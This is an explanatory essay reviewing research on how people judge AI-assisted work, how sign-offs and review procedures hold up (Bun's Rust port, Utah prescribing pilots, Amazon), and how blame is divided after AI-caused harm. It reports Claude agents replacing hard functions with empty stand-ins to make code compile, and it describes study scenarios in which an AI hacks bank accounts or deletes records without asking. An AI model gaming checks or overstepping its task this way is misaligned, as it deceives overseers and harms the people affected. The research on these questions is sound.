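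Since the words were identical, the lower ratings of quality look like a mistake. The drop in enjoyment is harder to call a mistake, because it was largely due to participants finding the writing less authentic when they thought AI had helped. Someone who reads a poem about grief to learn how another person felt has a reason to enjoy it less if nobody felt anything, but not to think the lines are clumsy.

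People may also act on the label less than their ratings suggest. Abel, an economist at Bowdoin College, gave 654 participants a short story labelled as human or AI writing and measured how much they would pay, or work, to finish it. The AI label lowered their ratings of the story but did not affect how long they spent reading or how much money or work they would give to finish it, even among the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

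Knowing that AI was involved can reduce people's trust in text they rely on for information. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), showed 547 people a work email or social media post supporting remote work, by someone called JT. The researchers then said that JT had written it alone, that JT had used AI to refine and present their thoughts, or that AI had written it without JT's oversight. People broadly judged the text less trustworthy, less authentic and less useful if AI was involved. They also thought it important that writers disclose AI use.

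Some of this seems reasonable. If JT never looked at the email, it is poor evidence of what JT thinks, and nobody has vouched for its contents. It is harder to see why help with presentation should make the same argument less useful. AI use is relevant to judging quality when a reader can't assess it directly. For example, a report may cite 40 sources that the reader hasn't opened, though the sensible response then is to open some of them.

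### How skilled the person is

Jessica Reif of Duke University became interested in the AI penalty after employees at several organisations said they were reluctant to use AI at work because of how it would look. Her team ran four experiments with more than 4,400 participants, according to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*. One, with 1,203 people, compared employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. Observers took AI use as a sign of low competence and motivation. Reif (2024) explains that AI reduces the effort and ability needed for a good result, so observers are unsure what they can infer about the person from it.

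That uncertainty justifies part of the penalty. An employer might believe that half of all applicants are strong writers. Without AI, strong writers produce a good cover letter 90% of the time and weak writers 30% of the time, so a good letter should raise the employer's estimate of the chance that the applicant is a strong writer from 50% to 75%. If AI lets both groups produce a good letter 90% of the time, a good letter written with AI should leave the estimate at 50%, and the employer is right not to treat it as evidence of writing skill.

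An employer can put the estimate below 50% only by assuming that weak writers use AI more often than strong ones. If 60% of weak writers and 40% of strong writers used it, the estimate would fall to 40%. Weak writers may use AI more often in some occupations, but an employer can't learn this from the letter. The employer also has to decide which skill the job needs. If everyone hired will write with AI, the quality of an AI-assisted letter is fairly direct evidence of how well the applicant will do.

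Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested what happens when a job explicitly rewards good work with AI. In July 2025 Almog hired 450 American freelancers through the platform Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "bicycle". After each choice, workers saw the recommendation of an AI system that was right 85% of the time. They could switch if it differed from their own answer. A human resources specialist would then score everyone, and the scores would influence who got a second session at double pay.

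Almog told all the workers that a specialist would predict accuracy in another session of the same AI-assisted task. For a random third of the workers, the specialist would see only their final accuracy. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI system's answer.

| | AI use hidden from the specialist | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
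| Switched, when the two answers differed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who matched or beat the AI system's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers didn't get better at spotting bad recommendations. When Almog simulated overriding some of the other group's switches at random, the loss of accuracy was almost the same.

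Half of the workers whose AI use was visible also learned that the specialist already knew about their strong track record. This made no difference, and some said the reassurance had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. They seem to have been most afraid of looking unsure of themselves. Almog let workers choose one strength to emphasise in their public feedback. When their AI use was private, 11.9% chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 25.8% when they expected the feedback to mention their AI use.

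Their fear had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to score one another's results, and paid them partly based on the accuracy of a co-worker they had rated highly. The workers added about one point to a score for each extra percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 points for each extra percentage point of switching. Three switches therefore lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

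Scoring like this encourages bad decisions. Switching to the AI system's answer can lower a worker's score by as much as 0.36 of a correct answer. At that penalty, switching improves the expected score only if it raises the chance of being right by more than 36 percentage points. Since the AI system is right 85% of the time, workers who want the highest score should keep their own answer whenever they are more than 49% sure of it. Someone who is 60% sure would keep an answer that is 25 points less likely to be correct than the AI system's.

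Frequent switching is somewhat relevant because it can mean that a worker has a poor eye, but it can also mean that the worker takes good advice. The scorers already knew how accurate each worker had been with the AI system's help, and every worker in the experiment did better with that help than without it. A penalty this large is probably a mistake when predicting performance in the same AI-assisted job.

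### What the person deserves

*The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on pay. In 13 studies with 4,956 participants, people consistently paid workers less if the workers had used AI, across different tasks, types of employment and forms of payment. An earlier version with 11 studies, *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025), describes payments to real gig workers. Average bonuses were $0.35 for AI users and $0.65 for other workers in one comparison (46% less), and $2.28 and $3.27 in another (30% less).

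The effect also appeared when the researchers held quality constant, so worse work can't fully explain it. Part of the explanation is that people thought AI users had put in less effort and had less *agency*, meaning that they were less the source of the main intellectual or creative contribution. Effort and agency are both relevant to what someone deserves, and the argument that AI makes credit harder to earn relies on much the same considerations.

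Even so, AI use is only a rough guide to effort or agency. Participants in the earlier version didn't reduce pay for workers who had help from another person, although a colleague's help can save just as much effort. What the payment is for also matters. A client who agreed a price for a logo and received a good one has no obvious reason to pay less because the designer used AI, unless the designer had promised not to. But a manager deciding on a bonus for exceptional effort could fairly ask how much effort there was.

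Some people will give up money to make AI users poorer. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) paid people to count emojis in five crowded grids, with a £1 bonus for getting all five right. Some could press a button to see an LLM's answer, which was always correct. A second group of 491 people, representative of the British population, then received 40p each and could spend it to destroy these bonuses. Each penny they spent destroyed 5p, and nobody received the destroyed money.

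On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of someone who had used the LLM for all five grids, which cost them about 7p. They destroyed about 10% when the person had never had access to the LLM, so some of this was general nastiness or curiosity. The amounts varied a lot, and half of the participants destroyed 20% or less, but the amount rose with every extra use of the LLM.

Everyone whose bonus was at risk had a perfect score, so quality can't explain the difference. The AI users also hadn't broken any rules, because the experimenters had given them the button. A participant might reasonably think that the AI users deserved a smaller bonus than people who had counted every frog, but paying to destroy their bonus money is harder to defend. Counting emojis is also unusual work, because the person has almost nothing left to do once the LLM has answered.

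In 2023, Earp and colleagues compared credit with blame in an experiment with 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Robin had written the post by hand, generated it with a standard LLM, or generated it with an LLM fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing. The post turned out to be full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

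| Country | Credit lost by using a standard LLM instead of none | Credit gained by using a personalised LLM instead of a standard one | Blame added by using a standard LLM instead of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 18.5 | 14.3 | 11.4 |
| United States | 24.7 | 17.6 | 5.5* |
| China | 11.8 | 5.1* | −3.1* |
| Singapore | No data | 17.6 | No data |

*Differences with an asterisk could easily be due to chance. A programming error spoiled the Singapore comparison with no LLM.*

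Personalisation restored most of the lost credit in Britain and the United States, even though Robin put no more work into the post. Participants seem to have counted the effort behind Robin's earlier writing. That is fair if the useful ideas came from that writing, but less fair if the fine-tuned model only copied Robin's style, and participants weren't told which.

Personalisation made no clear difference to blame in three countries. Chinese participants blamed Robin about five points more for using the personalised LLM, but this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for people's experience with LLMs and attitudes to technology. British participants blamed Robin more for using either kind of LLM, although Robin skimmed the post just as carelessly in every version. This is stronger evidence against the idea that AI leaves blame unchanged. The British participants may have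 thought that skimming is more reckless when the text comes from a machine known to produce false claims. The experiment can't show whether credit falls by more than blame rises, because a point of credit isn't equivalent to a point of blame.

### Telling people and being found out

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona studied trust in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three examples: students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed its output, did not prevent the drop.

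Trust involves all three judgements. A student may reasonably wonder whether the professor read the essay, and so doubt the grading itself. An investor who likes a firm's accounts has less reason to care who wrote its advertisement.

Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the AI use. In an essay republished by the University of Arizona as *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), they suggest that being upfront may therefore be the better policy. That depends on the chance of exposure. If disclosure lowers trust by 18 points and exposure would lower it by 30 (an invented figure), keeping quiet loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 18/30, or 60%. Few people who use AI for a report are that likely to be exposed, which may be one reason so few researchers disclose AI use in their papers.

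An organisation could raise the chance of exposure, and Schilke and Reimann mention AI detectors as one way to enforce a disclosure policy. But detectors also flag people who didn't use AI, who would then suffer the largest loss of trust. Reducing the loss of trust from disclosure seems safer. If that loss were six points instead of 18, disclosing would lose less trust on average than staying silent whenever the chance of exposure was above 20%.

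Part of the mistake may be trusting freelancers too much when they say nothing about AI. Most freelancers already use it, so a client should trust one who says nothing only slightly more than one who admits to using it. Trusting the silent one much more rewards concealment, even if the client is right to care about AI use.

People seem slightly suspicious of explicit denials. In the emoji experiment, participants saw either a record of someone's LLM use or that person's own report of it. They destroyed 11.5% of the bonus of people who reported no use, compared with 9.7% when the record showed no use. At the other extreme, they destroyed 32.3% for five reported uses and 35.8% for five recorded uses. Both gaps are small compared with the effect of using the LLM at all.

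### Who loses most, and whether familiarity helps

Kim and colleagues found a smaller penalty for using AI when an employment contract barred pay cuts. Freelancers and people who depend on discretionary bonuses are therefore probably more exposed than salaried staff. WorldatWork reports that using AI lowers perceived competence most for under-represented groups, but gives no data. Almog found that workers cut back on AI to a similar extent whatever their gender, ethnicity, education or experience on the platform. This suggests that the fear of judgement is widespread, but it doesn't show that evaluators treat all groups equally.

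The evidence is mixed on whether familiarity with AI makes people judge its use less harshly. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people who knew AI well and used it often still trusted others less for disclosing AI use, and a positive view of technology softened the effect only slightly. In the emoji experiment, regular LLM users increased the punishment less steeply as the other person's use rose. Liking technology, or claiming to know a lot about LLMs, had no such effect. Almog's returning workers had all used the AI system and benefited from it, yet they rated one another lower for using it.

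Personal use of AI may reduce the penalty a little, but it clearly doesn't remove it. The penalty might shrink more with time. The creative-writing experiments, which ran from March 2023 to June 2024, found it throughout, but models have since become far more capable and more people use them. Repeating one of those experiments unchanged could show inexpensively whether attitudes have changed.

### A procedure for evaluators

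An evaluator can avoid the clearest mistakes by separating the three judgements in time:

1. Judge the work before learning how the person made it, and write the judgement down.
2. Check what reading alone can't show, such as whether the sources exist and the calculations are right.
3. Ask what the person decided, what AI supplied and what the person checked.
4. Ask the person to defend one or two of the main decisions.
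5. Decide about skill and reward separately, using rules that the person knew in advance.

Experiments support the reason for judging work before seeing an AI label. The label changed people's ratings of identical texts, and evaluators who haven't seen it can't react to it. These studies did not test whether people keep to a written judgement after learning that AI was used. Reading the work first is not enough by itself, because in the experiment by Sahebi and colleagues, people read JT's message before they learned who had written it and still marked it down.

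The best evidence for asking what the person decided is Kim and colleagues' finding that workers recovered most of the lost pay if they had kept creative agency over the core task. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, told reporters that managers who hear only that someone used AI seem to assume it reduced the person's agency. The Next Web describes an IBM toolkit that could help by letting people record how much a chatbot generated and what a person checked, then turning this into a short statement.

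More detail doesn't always restore trust. Schilke and Reimann's participants lost trust even when the disclosure described a minor use or a human review. One reason may be that "a human reviewed this" doesn't tell readers whose ideas they are reading. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of news readers, found that not every AI disclosure creates a conflict between transparency and trust. About two-thirds of its participants preferred detailed disclosures, and most of those who preferred one line wanted the option to see more.

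The finding about contracts partly supports setting the rules for reward in advance. None of these experiments tested whether asking people to defend their decisions makes evaluations fairer, but asking can show whether they are able to, which a label can't. Alessio Artuffo, who runs the learning platform Docebo, argues that what matters is whether the person behind the work can defend it and fix it.

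The manager who receives the librarian's memo could first decide whether Sunday opening is a good proposal and whether the memo argues for it well, then ask why the trial should last six months. A librarian who accepted the chatbot's suggestion because six months would cover both term time and the summer holidays deserves credit for that judgement. A librarian who can't explain the six months has still submitted a good memo, and the manager has no reason to mark it down. But the manager should hesitate before asking that librarian to plan the next trial alone.

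## Deciding who answers for the work before it is released

In a *sign-off*, a named person approves a work before release and accepts accountability for it. Anyone can sign, so a signature is useful to readers only if the person understood the work well enough to defend it, had time to check it, and could have stopped its release.

### Understanding, time and authority

Ye's peer reviewer is formally responsible for a model's objections but can't defend them, and doesn't understand the work well enough to sign. One response is to ban the model, as the machine-learning conference ICML did in 2026 for one group of reviewers. It let another group use LLMs to understand papers and polish language. The organisers used hidden prompts to look for violations of the ban, then rejected hundreds of submissions linked to the suspect reviews.

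That probably deterred some people, but as Ye points out, detecting a model doesn't show whether the reviewer could defend the review. A reviewer who gets an objection from a model, checks it against the paper and agrees with it can defend it, while one who wrote a careless objection unaided may not be able to. Ye proposes that reviewers explicitly take responsibility for a few judgments, such as whether the paper is new, what its weaknesses are and whether to accept it. An editor could test this quickly by asking the reviewer to explain the most damaging objection in their own words.

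Whether someone has enough time is easier to check. At 300 words a page and 250 words a minute, the junior employee with an hour to approve 200 pages of generated text would need four hours just to read them, and more time to check the sources.

The authority to delay a release matters because, without it, a person who finds a serious error can only sign anyway or refuse and let someone else sign. If they sign, they may end up in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for something they couldn't prevent.

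### One engineer and 535,000 lines

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time for 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so the account isn't neutral, but it is unusually detailed.

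The original program had about 535,000 lines of code, not counting comments. Suppose a careful reviewer can read 400 lines an hour for eight hours a day:

- 535,000 lines ÷ 11 days ≈ 48,600 lines translated per day
- 535,000 lines ÷ 400 lines an hour ≈ 1,340 hours of reading
- 1,340 hours ÷ 8 hours a day ≈ 167 working days

A reviewer who read twice as fast would still need about 84 days. These figures are too low because they count the old code, while the change Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines. Reading those would take about 315 working days. Someone who did nothing else during the 11 days would have read 35,200 lines, about 3.5% of the new lines.

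Sumner read "a lot of the code" alongside the original, but relied mainly on other checks. The most important was Bun's existing test suite, which was written in TypeScript and so could test the Rust version just as it had tested the Zig one. On one platform, it made almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the code only after the whole suite passed on all six platforms, and confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

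Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and were instructed to assume the change was wrong. For example, they caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner also watched how the agents worked and saw that some, when asked to get the code to compile, replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions to stop this.

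After merging the code, Sumner's team first offered it in a test version that users could choose to install, and Claude Code began using it in June, before Bun's full release. The team also ran 11 rounds of AI security review and set up software that feeds random input to parts of the program around the clock.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions, or failures in things that had worked before, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction was inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so it ran during development but not in the finished product. A reviewer comparing the two versions line by line could easily miss this, and a second copy of the same model may well overlook the same things as the first.

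### What the engineer can vouch for

Sumner could honestly sign something like this:

> I chose the method and compared part of the new code with the old. The full test suite passed on six platforms, and I confirmed that the tests ran. Two AI reviewers examined each change. I have not read all of the code. If it breaks and you tell us, we will fix it.

The statement is an assurance about a process and some of the code. That is weaker than an assurance about every line, but no one person has ever been able to give that for a large software project. The close translation also helps, because engineers who knew the old code can find their way around the new code. A new program of the same size would have had no existing test suite and nobody who already understood it.

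A signer who vouches for only part of the work is still accountable for all of it. A user whose server crashes needs someone to investigate and fix it, whether or not that person ever read the faulty line, and the open-source policies that make contributors accountable don't exempt the parts they skimmed. The signer should therefore decide whether the process is good enough to justify accepting accountability for the parts they can't vouch for. Accepting it seems reasonable for Bun, where the team can usually fix a bug with an update, but would be much less reasonable for software that controls a radiation machine.

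### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has tried to write down in advance when a person may check less. In October 2026 a company called Nolla Health began a state-authorised pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne creams and gels to adults without a doctor's visit. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) and the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe three stages:

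| Patients | What physicians check | When |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription | Before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 in the next stage | A physician reviews every case | Afterwards, at least weekly |
| Later patients | A physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions, and every case with an escalation or side effect | Monthly for the sample |

To advance to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement between the AI system and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. The first two stages must also last at least four and eight weeks, respectively. A severe adverse event or critical failure puts every prescription back under human review.

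In the first stage, the physicians meet the conditions for a real sign-off if they have enough time for each case. From the second stage on, nobody can stop an individual prescription before it goes out, but each one still carries a physician's name and licence. Much like Sumner, that physician vouches for a procedure and answers for results they haven't seen.

The early stages can show whether the system usually agrees with physicians, but they can't rule out rare harms. If 3% of patients had a serious reaction, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none among the first 100. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that, according to Nolla's medical adviser, the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests help in judging the system's recommendations but are less useful for finding unexpected effects on patients.

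The monthly sample is weak for a similar reason. Suppose the system issues 200 prescriptions a month and one in 100 is wrong. A physician who reads 20 of them has only an 18% chance of seeing any of the wrong ones. Over a year the chance rises to about 91%, but by then the system would have issued about 24 wrong prescriptions. Patients who report side effects would reveal some of these sooner. This seems an acceptable risk for acne cream, and the pilot excludes oral drugs and patients who are pregnant.

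An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, shows why it matters who can stop the work. Its AI system renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot immediately but, despite its medical expertise, could not suspend it itself. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill at that stage. The AI office can end any agreement at any time, for any reason, but according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it declined to suspend the pilot.

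The office has since tightened one of Doctronic's conditions. The pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications needs its own 250. This is sensible because a good record with blood pressure pills is weak evidence of how the system handles diabetes. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford had also criticised the contract as unclear about Doctronic's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients. That should be settled before the first prescription, while everyone can still refuse the terms.

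### Senior approval at Amazon

A company can also require a more experienced person to approve AI-assisted work. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported, drawing on the Financial Times, that Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The report followed several outages on Amazon's retail website.

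Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false, and told Fortune (2026) that these engineers don't need senior sign-off. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice president wrote that safeguards for generative AI weren't fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon may have added some scrutiny without imposing the blanket rule that the newspapers described.

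A blanket rule would give the decision to someone who has the knowledge and authority to reject a change, but probably not the time to review it. If eight engineers each produce 1,000 lines a day with AI, a senior colleague reading 400 lines an hour would need 20 hours a day to review them. Restricting the rule to critical systems makes it far more practical. If Amazon's account is right, reviewing AI-written code wouldn't have prevented the outage, because no AI-written code was involved. Someone would have had to notice that the wiki was out of date.

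### When software checks the proof

Mathematicians can sometimes avoid the reading problem. When a proof assistant such as Lean has checked every step, as it did for the Riemann proof, nobody has to vouch for the steps. The person who signs still answers for whether the formal statement means what the announcement claims and whether the proof relies on any extra assumptions.

Checking what a theorem states is a much smaller job than checking its proof, but it isn't trivial. Suppose an AI system proves that every network with two particular properties is secure, but a slip in the definitions means that no network could have both. The theorem is true and the software accepts it, but it doesn't show that any real network is secure. Someone who understands the subject has to check whether the definitions fit any real network. Bun's tests left much more to trust than a proof would, because each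 test covers only the cases that someone thought to include.

### How often reviewers catch errors

All the other arrangements depend on people noticing when an AI system is wrong. Almog's experiment with blurred images allows a rough estimate of how often they do. Workers whose AI use was private were 79.1% accurate, while the AI system was 85% accurate, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

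The workers kept an answer that differed from the AI system's on about 17% of the images. Some of these decisions corrected an AI error and others rejected good advice. Since the workers scored 5.9 percentage points below the AI system, the rejections of good advice must have outnumbered the corrections by 5.9% of all images. The workers therefore corrected the AI system on at most 5.7% of images, while it was wrong on 15%. They fixed no more than about 38% of its errors and rejected good advice at least twice as often as they fixed bad advice.

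Blurred pictures are an unusually hard test because the workers had nothing to look up. A lawyer who can open the cited judgment should do much better. But the result is consistent with a review by Vaccaro and others, cited by Choudhuri and colleagues, that found people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. A reviewer helps most when they have information the AI system lacked, such as the original source or the patient's history.

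It may also help if people form their own view before they see the AI's. Choudhuri and colleagues cite other research that found people rely less on bad AI advice if they have to think for themselves first, though they then like the tool less. In the team's own study, two researchers similarly worked out categories for the interviews themselves, then had three AI models apply those categories to the transcripts as a check. The researchers reviewed each majority decision before it took effect and kept about 95% of their original assignments. They could defend the result because they had reached their own view first.

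### Signs of an empty sign-off

Some signs that nobody is really checking are visible from outside:

- The reviewer approves nearly everything.
- Approvals arrive faster than anyone could read the work.
- The reviewer can't explain a main decision, or name anything they left unchecked.
- Rejecting work costs the reviewer time, money or goodwill, while approving it costs nothing.
- Nobody can remember a sign-off that delayed a release.

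A high approval rate may reflect good work or careless approval, and an audit can tell them apart. Suppose a physician approves 998 of 1,000 AI prescriptions, and a second physician, who hasn't seen those decisions, finds that 30 of the 1,000 were wrong. The first physician caught at most two of the 30. If the second physician instead finds no errors among the 998, the approval rate looks deserved.

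Targets can give a company that pays its own reviewers more reason to prefer agreeable ones. Under Utah's rules, for example, a company can't advance if physicians disagree with its system more than 5% of the time. The first five months of results from the Doctronic pilot relied on reviews by the company's physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has started an independent review, which should be more informative than another month of reviews by the company's physicians.

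An organisation that can't afford a second reviewer for everything could plant a few known errors in the queue and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer finds only three out of ten, the organisation learns more about how well the review works than it would from a thousand approvals. It should tell reviewers about the test in advance, and somebody has to remove the planted errors before release.

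## How people divide blame after harm

If a piece of work does harm, people may blame the user, the company that supplied the AI system, the victim, or the system itself, rather than the person who signed off the work.

Early studies used cars and robots, and their results conflict. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions two on driving. Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a human driver and an automated one worked as a team and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less. In 2021, Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones across the situations tested.

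Studies have found conflicting effects of *autonomy*, or the freedom to choose what to do, on how much responsibility people assign to robots. In *Who is responsible?*, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) describe an experiment in which participants blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as its human partner, but blamed a non-autonomous one only about as much as the surroundings. In another experiment they cite, participants gave more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency.

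Experiments from 2026 use AI systems that assess loans or act as agents. Their main results appear to conflict, largely because the researchers asked different questions.

### A mistake shared with an AI system

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to imagine assessing loan applications at a bank. Half were paired with an AI system and half with a human colleague. Participants then learned that clients had complained of discrimination and that an audit had traced the mistake to their team. Nothing in the story showed which of the two had made it. Participants moved a single slider between themselves and their teammate to show who was more responsible. On average, those paired with an AI system assigned themselves more responsibility (47.81 out of 100) than those paired with a human colleague (40.81).

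Three more studies brought the total to 1,801 participants and found larger differences. In some versions, participants judged another employee instead of themselves.

| Who was judged | The team's mistake | Human's score with an AI teammate | Human's score with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Discriminatory lending (first study) | 48 | 41 |
| Another employee | Falsified financial information | 65 | 51 |
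| Another employee | Wrong file numbers | 65 | 54 |
| Participant | Loans that clients couldn't repay | 59 | 48 |
| Another employee | Discriminatory lending | 64 | 55 |
| Participant | Discriminatory lending | 56 | 45 |

Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that pairing people with AI leads them to take responsibility themselves, despite the usual tendency to avoid blame. The first study supports only the weaker claim that people blame an AI teammate less than they would blame a colleague. Participants with an AI teammate scored slightly below 50, the point of equal responsibility, which means they still held the AI system slightly more responsible than themselves. In the later studies, the human's score with an AI teammate rose above 50, most clearly when participants judged someone else.

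The proposed explanation is that people see AI systems as less autonomous. In the second study, participants used similar sliders to compare the teammates' autonomy. The human scored about 71 when paired with AI and 53 when paired with another human. In a statistical model, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which an AI teammate raised the human's responsibility. Other explanations fit the data less well. For example, participants thought the AI system had less of a mind than a human teammate, but this didn't predict how they assigned responsibility.

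This is fairly weak evidence about the cause, because the researchers measured perceived autonomy but didn't vary it. Participants also rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to match the responsibility they had already assigned.

Nyilasy and colleagues consider an even split correct because the story gave no reason to blame either teammate. That seems right for causal responsibility, but participants judged who was "more responsible for the outcome", which could also mean accountability. Only the human can explain the loans to the auditors and face discipline for them, so a participant who moved the slider towards the human wasn't necessarily mistaken.

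### An AI system that hacks a bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people a story in which Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants rated Brown and the AI system on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could give both a high score. They blamed the AI system (78.4) more than Brown (45). They also rated it as more of a cause of the losses and better able to foresee them.

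Carro and Lagnado then changed who made which decisions, and in a later study swapped the roles of the person and the AI system.

| What happened | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the AI system to hack the bank | 87 | 47 |
| Brown asks for money, and the AI system chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI system chooses both to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |
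| The AI system orders Brown to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| The AI system asks for money, and Brown chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

When Brown deliberately misused the system, participants blamed him far more than the system that carried out his order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that an AI system following an order seems less free to refuse than a person would be. The results with the roles swapped support this, since a person who hacked the bank on an AI system's orders scored 87 for blame, compared with 47 for an AI system that did so on a person's orders.

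The effect of the system's autonomy is hard to separate from that of Brown's intentions, though. Between the first and second rows, the AI system gains the freedom to choose its methods, but Brown also changes from a criminal into someone who made a vague request. In the third row the system chooses the goal as well, yet participants blamed it no more than in the second. They seem to have cared whether the system chose the crime, but not whether it had any further freedom.

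Brown's score of 49 in the third row is surprising, because in that version he only told the system that he wanted to raise funds for a political campaign. Carro and Lagnado take results like this as evidence against the responsibility gap, since people still hold humans responsible when an AI system acts autonomously. But the gap concerns who deserves blame, and people can blame someone who had no real control, as they do in a moral crumple zone.

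Participants blamed the user, Brown, less when the story included other parties. In one version, the system's developer hadn't done enough security testing, and participants gave Brown about 36 points of blame instead of 50. They did so even though this version also said he had left the system unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. Blame for the AI system changed little. Another version described the system as two components, an LLM that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Brown's blame fell to 28, although his request was the same. The groups were recruited for separate studies, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain, but the results suggest that a lawyer could reduce a user's blame by describing the AI system in more detail.

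### Why both results can hold

Nyilasy and colleagues compared a person who had an AI teammate with a person who had a human one, while Carro and Lagnado compared an AI system with its user in the same story. Their main results don't contradict each other because the comparisons differ, and the first loan study is consistent with both. Its participants gave an AI teammate 52 points of responsibility, slightly more than the 48 they gave themselves but less than the 59 they gave a human colleague.

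In the hacking studies, an AI system that chose to hack the bank scored 74 for blame, while a person who made the same choice scored 94. In both sets of experiments, an AI system got less blame than a human in its place, but it could still get more than its user, particularly when the user had asked for something innocent.

The stories also gave participants different information. The bank's audit blamed the team without identifying who had made the mistake, so participants had to rely on their general beliefs about people and AI systems. Carro and Lagnado's participants knew who had chosen to break the law.

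The scales aren't interchangeable. On the loan slider, assigning more responsibility to the human meant assigning less to the teammate. Brown and the AI system had separate scales, and their average scores of 45 and 78.4 add up to more than 100. Dividing 45 by the total would give Brown 36% of the blame, but participants weren't asked to divide it. Someone who gives both parties 100 may think that each is completely to blame, not half to blame.

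Separate scales can also show blame moving from a person to an AI system as the system does more of the work. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) told 300 adults aged 18 to 35 about a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating information. Participants rated the human reviewer and the AI system on separate seven-point scales.

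| The AI system's part | Human's responsibility | AI system's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Searched and organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Made a recommendation that the human could inspect and reject | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the human looked for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The reviewer in the last row gave a nearly empty sign-off, and participants held that reviewer less responsible than one who had weighed the evidence. This is compatible with the credit–blame asymmetry, because someone with less control can deserve less blame under the same standard. But it would be bad if people also excused reviewers who could have checked the evidence but didn't bother. Liu and Li's scenarios can't show whether people do, because the AI system's work, the reviewer's authority and the opportunities to intervene all changed at once.

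### Removing the AI system from the verdict

A court can't order an AI system to pay, so jurors who assign it part of the blame have to decide what to do with that share. Nguyen and colleagues studied this with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors, who each judged two of four cases. In one case, two business owners share a server, and one asks an AI system to fix his slow website. The system deletes the other owner's records without asking, causing a loss of $100,000. The victim had ignored two emails recommending backups.

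Participants first learned a simplified legal test, under which a party is at fault if it acted without reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer (who was also the system's developer) and the AI system.

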